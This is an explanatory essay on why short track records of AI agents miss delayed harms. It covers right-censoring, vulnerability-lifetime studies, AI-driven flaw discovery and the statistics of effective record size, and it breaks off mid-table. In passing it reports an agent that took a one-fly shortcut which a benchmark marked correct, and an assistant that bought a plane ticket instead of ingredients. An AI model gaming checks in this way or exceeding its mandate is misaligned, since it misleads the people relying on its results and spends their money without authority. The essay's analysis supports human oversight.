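# Delayed and latent harms that short AI track records cannot reveal

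## What delayed harms are and why a clean record can miss them

A delayed harm is damage that comes to light long after the action that caused it. Engineers, doctors and insurers have long dealt with such harms. They matter for artificial intelligence because of agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out the steps toward a goal, such as changing software, moving money or running part of an office. People mostly judge an agent's work when it is delivered, by whether the tests pass and the result looks right, but some of that work does damage months or years later. Organisations use the results so far to decide how closely to watch the agent, and those results don't include the later damage.

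At a conference in June 2025, the developer Sasha Levin said that a large language model had written all of a patch credited to him in the Linux 6.15 operating system, including its description. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch, and he presented it as an example of correct, efficient code, according to *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025). On the day that article appeared, a reader noticed that the patch had silently removed a marker, `__read_mostly`, which groups rarely written data together in memory. The marker is only a performance hint, and another reader thought the code might be better without it, so the harm was close to nil. But nobody had meant to remove it, and two experienced people had examined the change without noticing. The maintainer who accepted the patch explained in *ReviewGPT* (nevets, 2025) that he had believed Levin wrote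 it, and Levin would not have removed the marker without saying so.

### How a record comes to replace review

A track record lists a system's past actions and the harms found so far. The model's patch counted as a success when the maintainer accepted it, and it might well still count as one if Levin had never given his talk.

Review is a check by a person or a separate system before an AI action takes effect. In software, it usually means that a colleague, or increasingly a second AI agent, reads a change before it joins the main code. Elsewhere, it may mean that a manager approves a payment. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of an assistant that is told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. The user finds out too late for a refund. The purchase would not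 have gone through if the system had required explicit approval first.

But an agent loses much of its practical value if its users have to check everything it does, as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*. So users are under constant pressure to check less, and a good track record gives them a reason to. An operator who has approved 500 changes without regret starts reading every fifth one, then only those that touch payments, and eventually lets the agent proceed alone. This can happen without anyone adopting a rule. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because the people watching them grow complacent. In the Linux case, the maintainer relaxed because of Levin's good record, not the model's.

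Review is one of the ways harms get onto the record, so an organisation that checks less will find less. Its record will then look cleaner, which gives it a better argument for checking less again.

Passi and Singh describe a case from a biology laboratory in which researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the benchmark marked it correct. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. If they had checked only the output, they would have recorded a success and gained confidence in a method that could fail on the next batch of flies.

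### Detection delay and right-censoring

Detection delay is the time between an action and the discovery of the harm it caused. It varies widely, even within one type of harm, such as software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. Publicly listed vulnerabilities carry a CVE number.

On 18 June 2026, a change co-written by GitHub's Copilot Autofix, a tool that proposes repairs to code, introduced a security hole in a public project of the data company Snowflake. Anyone could run commands on the project's build machine by filing a bug report with a specially crafted title. Nagli (2026), in *How Copilot Created & Red Agent Found a CI/CD Bug*, reports that an AI agent from the security firm Wiz found the hole five days later and that Snowflake closed it the same day. Wiz sells such agents and was publicising a success, so five days is hardly a typical delay.

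The other case took far longer to come to light. On 5 March 2025 the coding agent Devin created a new file in wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices. The file handled a secret value in a way that lets an attacker with physical access compromise the key by disturbing the chip at the right instant. The flaw was publicly listed 379 days later, on 19 March 2026, according to *CVE-2026-3503* (2026), an entry in Vibe Security Radar. This tracker traces listed flaws back to the changes that introduced them and checks for the signatures of AI tools. The true detection delay is somewhat shorter, since a researcher has to report a flaw before anyone lists it. wolfSSL rated the flaw low in severity, and its developers fixed it within two days. But ordinary tests run the code on a chip that is working properly and check the answer, so the flawed code could have passed them indefinitely.

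If someone had drawn up Devin's track record in the autumn of 2025, it would have counted as a success. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, a gap in the data that arises because observation stopped before late events could occur. On a timeline running from left to right, the missing events lie beyond the right-hand edge. Medical trials have the same problem with patients who are still alive when the trial closes, because researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long.

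With invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

1. An agent makes 100 changes at the start of each month for a year. Two in every 100 contain a flaw, and each flaw comes to light exactly ten months after the change.
2. End of month 9: 900 changes, 18 flaws in the code, none found.
3. End of month 12: 1,200 changes, 24 flaws in the code to date, 6 found. The apparent flaw rate is 0.5%.
4. The agent now stops work, and the remaining flaws surface month by month.
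5. End of month 21: 1,200 changes, all 24 flaws found. The rate is 2%, as it was all along.

The agent's flaw rate was the same throughout. After nine months its operator has 900 changes with no known harms, but that record provides no information about flaws of this type. At month 12, dividing the 6 known flaws by the 300 changes that are at least ten months old gives the correct rate of 2%, while dividing by all 1,200 changes gives only 0.5%. Growth in the number of changes makes this underestimate worse. If the agent had made 1,000 changes in month 12 instead of 100, the apparent rate would have dropped below 0.3% with no improvement in the work.

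A clean record of 900 changes is still good evidence about the many harms that surface within hours, such as a crash, a failed build or a deleted file. The mistake is to be equally confident about harms that had no time to appear.

Human work can also contain delayed harms. When someone at Levin's talk asked whether people might trust model output too much, he replied that humans are often wrong too. The wolfSSL case gives him some support, since Vibe Security Radar notes that the same design already existed in older, human-written code. A programmer's record is also right-censored, but a programmer usually needs years to make 900 changes, so many of them are old enough for their flaws to have surfaced. An agent can make 900 changes in a week, so all of them may be too recent for that.

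### Latent harms, cumulative harms and rare large losses

Before the current coding agents existed, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) listed delayed harms among those to expect as AI systems gained agency. It defined a delayed harm as one whose cause has a non-immediate impact. That definition covers cases that have little in common except the delay, and their differences affect what review can do about them.

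A latent harm is a defect present from the moment of the action but not yet noticed. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Wasmtime, a program that runs untrusted code in isolation. A change altered the kind of number that one part of the program expected, but another part, which the change did not touch, kept sending the old kind. The program could then access the wrong table of data. All the code needed to find the problem was there on the first day, but a reviewer who read only the changed lines would not have seen all of it. Some latent defects are omissions. Hanqing Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that an agent that builds something without authentication has produced "a design flaw baked in from the start".

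Cumulative harm builds up over many actions, none of which causes it alone. Chan and colleagues warn that even low-stakes decisions, each inconsequential, can add up to harm that is destructive and hard to repair. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. A reviewer could examine each recommended rent carefully and find nothing to object to, so detecting this kind of harm requires measuring the total effect.

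With a rare large loss, nothing goes wrong until the loss happens. For example, an agent might sell insurance against a market crash, collecting 1 dollar a month with a 1-in-100 chance each month of paying out 150. It would lose about 50 cents a month on average, yet have a 79% chance of getting through two years without a payout. Its profits over those two years would be genuine, and a later inspection would find no hidden defect. A reviewer can catch the problem beforehand only by asking how much the position could lose, which the record of past gains does not show.

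### Who notices, and by what sign

Vulnerabilities are latent harms, and outsiders very often find them. In its public list of vulnerabilities, wolfSSL thanks university researchers, security firms or independent hunters for many of the entries, and people working with AI models for some recent ones. The company found others through its own testing. Ideally, whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately and it is then repaired. Otherwise, the first sign is an intrusion or stolen data for sale. Yang and colleagues note that a vulnerability missed at review can persist for years.

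Technical debt means shortcuts in software that make later changes slower, costlier or riskier. It fits two of the categories: it is latent, because each shortcut is in the code from the first day, and cumulative, because shortcuts that each cause little delay can together slow a team severely. The developers who next have to change the code notice it when their estimates keep growing and repairs in one place break something in another. Researchers can detect part of the problem earlier by following individual defects through a project's history, as *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) does for changes written by AI, but a count of surviving defects is only an indirect measure of the hours developers lose to them.

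In a compounding financial position, the investor or AI agent keeps reinvesting the gains in the same bet. If the bet wins steadily but occasionally loses a great deal, it belongs with the rare large losses, and compounding puts more money at stake the longer the good run lasts. A risk manager may notice the danger in time by calculating how the position would fare in a bad month. Otherwise, people tend to discover it when a lender demands more collateral or the account balance drops.

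Institutional knowledge is what an organisation's people know about how and why its systems work, much of it unwritten. Its loss is cumulative and probably the hardest of the four to see, because the work still gets done. *Agents and the Hidden Cost of Making Things Easier* (2026) describes a case that predates AI agents, in which a famous Formula One team ran its entire race strategy from one spreadsheet that only its maker understood. This came out when a new head of strategy arrived and a consultant asked how things had worked before. Such losses tend to surface this way, when a newcomer or someone handling a breakdown asks a question that nobody can answer. In software, the loss may also affect code review. One commenter on Corbet's article predicted a shortage of future reviewers, because junior developers who leave the understanding to a model never learn enough to review code. Another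 replied that juniors who have to check a model's output might learn to read code sooner.

By 2026 the concern applied to AI work already in use. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, write that AI-generated security patches are entering codebases everywhere with "as-yet-unknown long term consequences". *Agents and the Hidden Cost of Making Things Easier* argues more broadly that AI postpones the hard parts of the work and concentrates them, leaving people to debug at two in the morning something no one fully understands. It names cybersecurity as the field where the postponed problems show most clearly. They are also easiest to date there, because a public code archive can show when a flaw was introduced and a public listing shows when it became known. Nobody keeps comparable records of forgotten know-how or of the shortcuts that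 slowed a team down.

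## How long security flaws stay hidden, and whether AI search shortens the wait

Software projects usually keep a dated record of every change to their code. When someone repairs a vulnerability, a researcher can search the record for the change that introduced it and count the days between the two changes. Researchers call this count the flaw's lifetime. It is slightly longer than the detection delay because it includes the time from discovery to repair, but that has mostly been weeks or months, while discovery has mostly taken years.

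### Dating a flaw

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured vulnerability lifetimes in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the browsers Firefox and Chromium, and the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. The US National Vulnerability Database listed 11,959 CVEs for these projects. The researchers matched 5,914 of them to the changes that fixed them and calculated lifetimes for 5,436 of those.

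A flaw's starting date is hard to find because a code archive rarely records which change caused the flaw. Archive software has a "blame" command that shows when a line was last altered. Earlier researchers ran it on the lines that a repair had deleted or modified and took the most recent date. This gives a safe minimum for how long the flaw existed, but when Alexopoulos and colleagues checked it against known cases, it was 347 days too short on average. Another method picks the change that the command returns most often, but in their check it was right only about 40% of the time.

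The researchers estimated when each flaw was introduced instead of identifying the exact change that introduced it. For every line a fix deleted, and for certain lines around the code it added, their program finds the change that last modified that line. It then averages the dates of those changes, giving more weight to changes that account for more of the lines. If three suspect lines date from 2012 and one from 2016, the estimate is 2013. The researchers tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced, many of them by the Ubuntu security team. It overestimated the flaws' lifetimes by 117 days on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. An estimate for any single flaw is therefore nearly useless. The errors largely cancel over hundreds of flaws, and the researchers reported no average based on fewer than 20.

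The flaws had a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, a little over four years, and a median of 1,078 days. Developers fixed a tenth of them within 188 days and a fifth within 376. The longest-lived tenth lasted more than 3,520 days, or nearly ten years.

The lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution. On the fitted curve, the share of flaws still in the code after *t* days is e^(−*t*/1501), which gives a half-life of 1,501 × ln 2, or about 1,040 days. The fit is good for lifetimes of up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the flaws. A constant chance of discovery would produce exactly this curve. Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that the order of discovery within a project looks random, rather than running from easy flaws to harder ones. If so, a flaw that has gone unnoticed for two years is no closer to discovery than it was on its first day. The curve can also be used to calculate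 how much reassurance a clean record of a given age should provide.

Vulnerability lifetimes vary widely between projects, averaging 758 days in Chromium and 2,602 in OpenSSL. Some of that gap probably reflects the age of the code, because lifetimes in the projects studied rose and fell with the average age of all the code. Whatever the cause, an organisation that estimates its own detection delay from another project's data could be wrong by years.

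Alexopoulos and colleagues also checked whether a better search tool, fuzzing, had shortened the time flaws stay hidden. Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. It became common in open-source work around 2016 and is best at finding memory-handling mistakes. If it had sped up discovery, the lifetimes of memory flaws in Linux should have diverged from those of other flaws, but the two moved together from 2011 to 2020.

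Fuzzing may still have sped up the discovery of flaws outside the sample, because the main Linux fuzzer, syzkaller, had led to more than 3,000 repairs, most of which never received a CVE number. Fuzzers also kept finding old flaws for years. One researcher reported a batch of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and then a different team found more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively.

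### Ordinary bugs in the Linux kernel

Linux developers who fix a bug are expected to add a line beginning `Fixes:` that identifies the change that introduced it, which makes it easier to work out how long the bug existed. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 pairs of fixes and the changes that introduced the bugs. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7, but 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years, and one lasted 20.7.

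Linux vulnerabilities averaged 1,733 days (4.7 years) in the earlier study, more than twice as long as the bugs in Qu's. Only 158 of Qu's records carry a CVE number, so hers are mostly ordinary bugs. Many ordinary bugs are noticed because they crash something, but a vulnerability may have no visible effect until somebody attacks it. The longer figure is therefore probably the better guide for security flaws.

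Bugs also lasted longer in the parts of the kernel that fewer people test. They averaged 4.2 years in drivers for CAN bus, a niche network protocol, and 1.4 years in graphics code, which has its own fuzzing tools. Race conditions, in which the result depends on the exact timing of two operations, averaged 5.1 years, with a median of 2.6. They are hard to catch because the same test can pass a million times before the timing goes wrong.

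Alexopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between types of flaw within a project, which seems to contradict Qu's finding that race conditions stay hidden longer in Linux. In the Alexopoulos data for Linux, timing flaws stayed hidden longest on average, but the differences between types were small enough to be due to chance, and in Chromium timing flaws had the shortest average. Qu had far more Linux bugs, but she sorted them by keywords in their descriptions and left many unclassified. Race conditions may well stay hidden longer in Linux, but the evidence is mixed.

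One of Qu's cases is a bug that lasted 19 years in code that runs constantly. In August 2006 a developer fixed a deadlock (parts of a program waiting for each other forever) in netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. The kernel keeps a record of each connection it tracks, counts how many tasks are using that record, and frees the memory when the count reaches zero. The fix removed a step that lowered the count. In one unusual situation the kernel then counted the same task twice but subtracted it only once, so the count never reached zero and the memory was never freed.

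The bug introduced by the 2006 change made affected machines slowly lose memory, and an attempt to shut down a container (an isolated environment for running programs) could hang indefinitely, but nothing crashed at the time. Another developer fixed the bug in August 2025. To reproduce it, he had to run one particular test script in a loop for about 20 minutes, which apparently nobody had done before. Anyone who judged the 2006 change by the deadlock it was meant to fix would have considered it a success.

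### Has discovery become faster?

The most hopeful result in Qu's data is the rise in the share of bugs that developers fixed within a year, from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 31% for 2014, 54% for 2018 and 69% for 2022. She calls this real progress and offers the one-year share as a fairer comparison than average lifetimes, which she acknowledges are right-censored for recent years.

The 0% results from the tag's late adoption. *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, a table on the Linux news site LWN, shows no tagged fixes in the releases of 2010. The tag took its present form in October 2013, and in mid-2014 Keller (2014) was still explaining it to developers as something new in *Documentation/SubmittingPatches*. If a bug was introduced in 2010 and fixed in 2011, the fix had no tag, so Qu's program could not find it. A bug from 2010 could enter her data only if it survived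 for about three years, which also inflates the average lifetime for that year, which she puts at 9.9 years. The 31% for 2014 is probably too low as well, because developers were still adopting the tag.

The rise from 54% to 69% is more solid, but right-censoring affects it too. Each figure is a share of the bugs found so far, so the 2022 figure omits bugs that were still hidden when Qu collected her data in January 2026. Her numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect. Across the whole data set, 57% of bugs were found within a year and 13.5% took more than five years. Leaving out that 13.5%, as a shorter period of observation would, raises the one-year share to 66% even though no bug was found sooner. Perhaps half of the improvement between 2018 and 2022 comes from this effect. The rest may well be real. Qu thinks syzkaller, which dates from 2015, other detection tools and a larger number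 of reviewers probably drove it.

### Flaws missing from the archives

Both data sets include only flaws that someone has found and repaired. The four-year average therefore leaves out flaws that are still hidden, and each old one found later will push the average higher. The data have other gaps because many vulnerabilities never receive a CVE number, Alexopoulos and colleagues could not match about half of the CVEs to a repair, and only 28% of the kernel changes that mention a fix carry the tag Qu relied on.

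In an older study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the people who maintain the software. According to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), RAND's announcement of the work, these flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years between their private discovery and their public disclosure. A quarter became public within 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Unlike the archive studies, these figures leave out the time before a flaw was first discovered.

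Almost 40% of the flaws in the collection RAND studied were still publicly unknown when it reported. Skilled people had already found them, but a study of public archives would have missed every one. Each flaw had about a 5.7% chance per year of being found by somebody else. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and possibly idiosyncratic. The collection also dates from a time when finding such flaws took skilled human work.

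### What Project Glasswing found

In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that a new language model from Anthropic was finding previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was 27.

The researchers gave a copy of the model a project's source code in a container with no internet connection and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, picked out places where it might fail and ran the program to check. Other copies worked on other files, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy screened out trivial reports.

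One result was a flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that people have fuzzed about as thoroughly as any program. The flaw began in 2003 as a mistake with no security consequences and became a vulnerability in 2010, when somebody reorganised the surrounding code. Every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it since.

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, mostly within a month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

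The company also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the numbers of reports and patches for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
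| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

False alarms explain little of the drop. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has checked yet. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94%), including duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. But most candidates were still waiting for review, and Anthropic writes that it had not reported many confirmed bugs to maintainers because it lacked the capacity. It sent well over half of its reports directly to maintainers, without the outside review.

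Maintainers, often volunteers, then have to write the repair. In May, Anthropic said that some had asked it to slow down. The company expected more patches as the usual 90-day period for repairs ran out. It also noted that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the patch count is somewhat too low. By November the patched share had doubled, but only to an eighth.

Other sources show similar pressure. *Issues found*, a tally by Trail of Bits, a security firm that also searches with AI, lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases and 466 accepted repairs, or 23%. The firm often supplies a proposed repair with its report, which may explain why its share is higher. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 10,492 reviewed security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub between January and 23 September 2026, against 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the three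 previous full years. The paper reports signs that AI agents had helped with the repairs behind 469 advisories, most of them from 2026. GitHub's reviewers did not process those advisories clearly faster or slower than the rest.

Whether a flaw appears in a track record depends on who has found it. A candidate flaw on Anthropic's list is not yet part of the track record of whoever wrote the code, because nobody has told them. So far, AI search has shortened the time until somebody finds a flaw much more than the time until the people responsible hear of it.

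### Why the average delay rises first

A tool that finds old flaws raises the measured delay at first. Suppose a project repairs 100 flaws a year, with an average age of two years. A new tool then finds another 50 in one year, with an average age of 12 years. The average for that year rises to (100 × 2 + 50 × 12) / 150, or about 5.3 years, even though the 50 old flaws were found sooner than they would have been without the tool. Once the old flaws are gone and the tool catches new ones within months, the average drops well below two years.

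Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing to produce this rise and fall but saw no sign of it. It is easier to see in Qu's figures. Bugs repaired in 2025 had a mean lifetime of 2.8 years, compared with 2.1 for the full history, because they included a backlog of very old bugs. The difference was larger for networking code, at 5.2 years compared with 2.9. The bugs found through Glasswing are also old, so the average delay for repairs made in 2026 will probably be longer than 1,501 days, but that would not mean discovery had slowed down.

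A better method is to group flaws by the date of the change that caused them and count how many were found within, say, a year. For code written in the second half of 2026, that year does not end until the second half of 2027. An agent's recent record consists of code that is still too new to measure this way. There are good reasons to expect shorter delays where developers run a strong model on every new change, but researchers cannot yet confirm this from the archives.

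### Disclosures and attacks after Glasswing

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, estimated how access to the model affected the companies that had it. He compared 13 Glasswing firms, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Any other industry-wide change in spring 2026 should have affected both groups, so he attributes the difference in their growth to the model. His data cover the six months before the April launch and the six months after it.

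Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more vulnerabilities per firm each month, from a starting level of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by even more. Discoveries credited to the average firm's own security team rose from about 4 a month to 32. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the firms weren't clearing out old reports.

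The 120% estimate depends a good deal on the comparison group. Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, and the Chinese firms are smaller, follow stricter disclosure rules and have their own AI tools. When Mosk used 26 large firms from other countries instead, the increase was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. But that comparison had to stop in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June, so it misses the steepest growth, which came later. Access very likely raised disclosures, but "more than doubled" may overstate the increase.

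Mosk could not directly measure how long flaws in closed-source software had gone undetected, because the makers don't publish their archives. The nearest substitute is a count of flaws that appear in an unusually large number of product versions, which suggests they are old. That count rose by about 80%. The model was evidently finding plenty of old flaws in commercial software too, but they did not make up most of the increase.

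The share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change, at least relative to the 26 large firms. If disclosures rise by 120% and attackers exploit as many flaws as before, the share falls by 55% even though no attacks have been prevented. Mosk makes the same point and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". His counts rule out a doubling of attacks but are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

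The model's discoveries may still prevent attacks later. Before the model was available, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used in those six months, so any benefit from removing hidden flaws would take time to appear. If attackers get comparable models, they can search for the same flaws.

Independent researchers, who had no access to the model, changed where they looked. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend, but the shift suggests that AI search in one place can lead to flaws being found sooner elsewhere, by freeing people to look at code that fewer had examined. It also means that how long a flaw stays hidden depends heavily on who is looking, and so can change within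 months.

### How much AI search misses

The 94% confirmation rate is the share of reported flaws that are real, not the share of all flaws that the model catches. A search could score 94% and still miss most of the flaws in a program. Measuring the misses directly would require a complete list of the flaws in a large real program, and no such list exists.

The next best evidence comes from running a stronger search after a weaker one. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, to search Firefox 148 for vulnerabilities. It then used Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 and found and fixed 271, which Anthropic describes as over ten times more than the earlier model had found. If both searches had covered the same code with the same effort, the first would have caught less than a tenth of what the two found together. Effort may have differed and some code was new, so the true share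 could be higher. Even so, Firefox still contained hundreds of vulnerabilities a few months after an AI search.

Carlini and colleagues ran a more even comparison, giving each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and grading the worst crash it caused. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused between 150 and 175 crashes of the mildest grade and about 100 of the next. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in those two grades, as well as more serious ones that the earlier models almost never caused. By this measure, the earlier models missed at least half of the crashes the newer model could cause, though a crash is not always a vulnerability.

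The number of runs also matters. The researchers ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A team that pays for ten runs and finds nothing serious has therefore learned fairly little about whether serious flaws exist.

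To estimate how many fish are in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark and release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch. The same arithmetic can estimate how many security flaws a piece of software contains. If one search finds 100 flaws, an independent search finds 80, and 20 are on both lists, the first search caught about a quarter of what the second one found, which suggests a total of around 400. The method assumes that the two searches have unrelated blind spots. Two AI models trained on similar material may overlook the same flaws, which makes their lists overlap more than independent lists would and the estimate too low. Shared blind spots are also a problem when one agent reviews another agent's code.

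A detector that checks each change as it arrives has the same difficulty. Qu trained a small model to do this. It flagged 92.2% of the harmful changes in a test set from 2024 and only 1.2% of the safe ones, and it rated the netfilter change of 2006 as high risk. But the test could only use harmful changes that somebody had already identified, so neither figure measures how well the model finds types of bug that people also overlook.

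### Repairs made in a hurry

The rush of discoveries leads to many repairs, and each repair can introduce a new flaw. A repair introduced the netfilter bug. Qu describes another case from the same part of the kernel. A developer added a feature in 2020, and in 2024 a colleague noticed that it lacked a safety check. The colleague could not make the code crash but added a check anyway. A year later a security researcher found a way around the check, and the developers had to repair the code again. Qu considers incomplete repairs like this common.

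A security tool that Anthropic released to business customers in 2026 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source projects took two weeks to patch on average. It is hard to say whether people reviewed these repairs as carefully as they would have in a year with fewer of them.

Mosk found no sign that repairs had become slower. For flaws reported through one large programme, his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, and Linux distributors typically passed on repairs within a day, as before. But he counted only flaws that vendors had both repaired and disclosed, so those still waiting in a queue are missing. He also measured the speed of repairs, not their quality. A repair that breaks something at once will attract complaints within hours. But if a patch from May 2026 introduced a new vulnerability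 into the Linux kernel, and it lasts as long as the average in the archive, it will be found in early 2031.

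## What a clean record proves when harm takes years to appear

Suppose an AI agent has made 10,000 changes to a program in 90 days, and nobody has found a vulnerability in any of them. We can use the archive figures to calculate how much that record should reassure us.

It would be easy to calculate how much a clean record proves if every flaw appeared immediately. If each change contains a flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* changes are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, they rule out anything above 3/*n*, a bound called the rule of three. For 10,000 clean changes, the upper bound is 0.03%, or an average of three flaws per 10,000 changes.

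The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast dye for medical scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%. The old dye caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the clean record could not rule out that the new dye was ten times as dangerous.

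### Effective record size

When harms surface late, an action with no known harm may be harmless, or it may have caused a harm that nobody has found yet. Let *F*(*a*) be the chance that somebody has found a harm by the time the action is *a* days old. The chance that an action of that age has no known harm is

(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *F*(*a*)) = 1 − *pF*(*a*).

Multiplying this over all the actions gives the chance of a clean record, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*p* × Σ*F*(*a*ᵢ)), where Σ*F*(*a*ᵢ) is the sum of *F* over every action in the record. Setting that equal to 5% gives

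upper bound on *p* ≈ 3 / Σ*F*(*a*ᵢ).

The sum replaces *n* as the effective record size. It is the number of past actions, each weighted by the chance that any harm it caused would have been found by now. A change made 15 years ago adds nearly 1 to the sum, while a change made this morning adds almost nothing.

Cancer researchers use the same formula. In an early drug trial, doctors raise the dose in steps and watch for severe side effects, which can take months to appear. If they watch each patient for three months and three new patients join every month, about six more people will need a dose before the first three patients' results are available. Lin and Yuan (2018), in *Time-to-Event Model-Assisted Designs to Accelerate Phase I Clinical Trials*, weight each patient still under observation by the chance that a side effect would have appeared already. In one of their examples, two patients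 have finished the observation period unharmed and three are partway through, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the doctors proceed as if 3.2 patients had finished. Lin and Yuan show that this approximation causes very little error unless side effects are extremely common.

The simplest weight is the fraction of the observation period that has passed. *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* (2026) criticises it as ad hoc, because side effects may cluster early or late, and the weights would then misrepresent the evidence. Lin and Yuan found in simulations that this weight still works well. But their trials have a fixed observation period, after which every patient counts fully. Software has no cut-off like this, so the shape of *F* matters much more.

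### Ten thousand changes in 90 days

For security flaws, the archive study described earlier supplies a curve: *F*(*a*) = 1 − e^(−*a*/*m*), with a mean delay *m* of 1,501 days. If an agent makes *r* changes a day for *T* days, its changes are spread evenly over all ages from 0 to *T*. The sum becomes an integral:

effective record size = *r* ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−*a*/*m*)) d*a* = *r*[*T* − *m*(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))].

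For the 10,000 changes:

1. The rate *r* is 10,000 / 90, or 111.1 changes a day.
2. *T*/*m* is 90 / 1,501, or 0.05996, so 1 − e^(−*T*/*m*) is 0.05820.
3. Multiplying by *m* gives 87.35 days, which leaves 2.65 of the 90.
4. Multiplying by *r* gives an effective record size of about 294.

The upper bound on the flaw rate is therefore 3 / 294, or about 1%, instead of 0.03%. The program could contain around 100 vulnerabilities and still have a clean record.

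While *T* is much shorter than *m*, e^(−*T*/*m*) is close to 1 − *T*/*m* + *T*²/(2*m*²), and the formula reduces to *rT*²/(2*m*). The effective size grows roughly as the square of elapsed time, because a longer record contains more changes and each of the earlier ones has also had longer to fail. Speed helps less:

| Record | Changes | Effective size | Share that counts | Upper bound on flaw rate |
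|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 90 days at double speed | 20,000 | 588 | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 180 days | 20,000 | 1,153 | 5.8% | 0.26% |
| 365 days | 40,556 | 4,554 | 11% | 0.07% |
| 90 days of work, then 275 days of waiting | 10,000 | 1,919 | 19% | 0.16% |

Twenty thousand changes spread over 180 days provide almost twice as much evidence as the same number made in 90. To reach a bound of 0.03% within 90 days, the agent would have to make about 340,000 changes without a known flaw. Even after a full year at the original rate, only about 11% of the record counts as evidence.

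### Rare harm or slow harm

All of these figures assume a known delay curve, but nobody has measured one for a new agent's flaws, and a short record is not enough to estimate it. In the early months, the number of flaws found is roughly *p* × *rT*²/(2*m*). Multiplying both *p* and *m* by ten leaves that number unchanged, so the record gives information about *p*/*m* but almost none about *p* itself.

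Consider two agents that each make 10,000 changes in 90 days and then stop:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
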